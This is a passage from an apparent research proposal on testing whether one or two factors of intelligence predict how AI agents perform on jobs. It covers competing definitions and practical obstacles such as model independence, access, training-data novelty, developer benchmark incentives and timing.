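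The two-part account would gain the most support if two factors fitted the data better than one, with efficiency predicting performance on routine jobs and success on novel tasks predicting performance on unusual ones. If one factor predicted performance on both kinds of job just as well, a general-factor theory would explain the results equally well and more simply. If success on novel tasks predicted performance on both and efficiency added nothing, that would favour Gignac and Szodorai's account, which leaves practised skill out of intelligence. If the best predictor was how quickly agents improved during practice, that would favour Chollet's account.

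Testing agents under different computation budgets would show whether Legg and Hutter's decision to leave computation out of their definition matters. The omission would do little harm if agents ranked the same under every budget, but if the ranking often changed, the definition would miss something that matters for real work. If an ordinary benchmark total predicted performance on the later jobs as well as any other measure, employers would have little practical reason to use a more elaborate one.

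### What stands in the way

Finding 100 independent AI systems is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Krakauer's 39 models came from only seven organisations, and several were successive versions of the same product. Smaller developers often start from a larger company's model. A study might have to treat each family of related models as a single case, which would leave too few cases to distinguish one factor from two unless the factors were very different. People are easier to recruit in large numbers, but they get tired and can't practise for the equivalent of a million steps.

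Researchers also need access to the models. Zhang and colleagues had the resources to train only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and they note that some commercial providers don't easily allow outsiders to train theirs. And researchers can't be sure that a task is novel to a model if they don't know what was in its training data.

Developers have reasons to prepare for any test that affects their reputation. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this as a game between companies and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, meaning a state where no company could gain by changing its strategy alone. Under mild conditions, giving every model the same training before the test produces an equilibrium that ranks the models by their underlying quality. Equal practice could therefore make the familiar half of the study fairer, but not the novel half, because tasks the models had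 practised would no longer be novel.

Timing is also a difficulty. The tasks can't be too easy or too hard, because the scores need to vary, and models improve so quickly that tasks of the right difficulty in spring may be too easy by autumn. A developer may also withdraw a model before the six-month follow-up, so the researchers would need to keep a working copy of every system they tested. They could do this for models with public weights, but would need the developer's cooperation for the rest.
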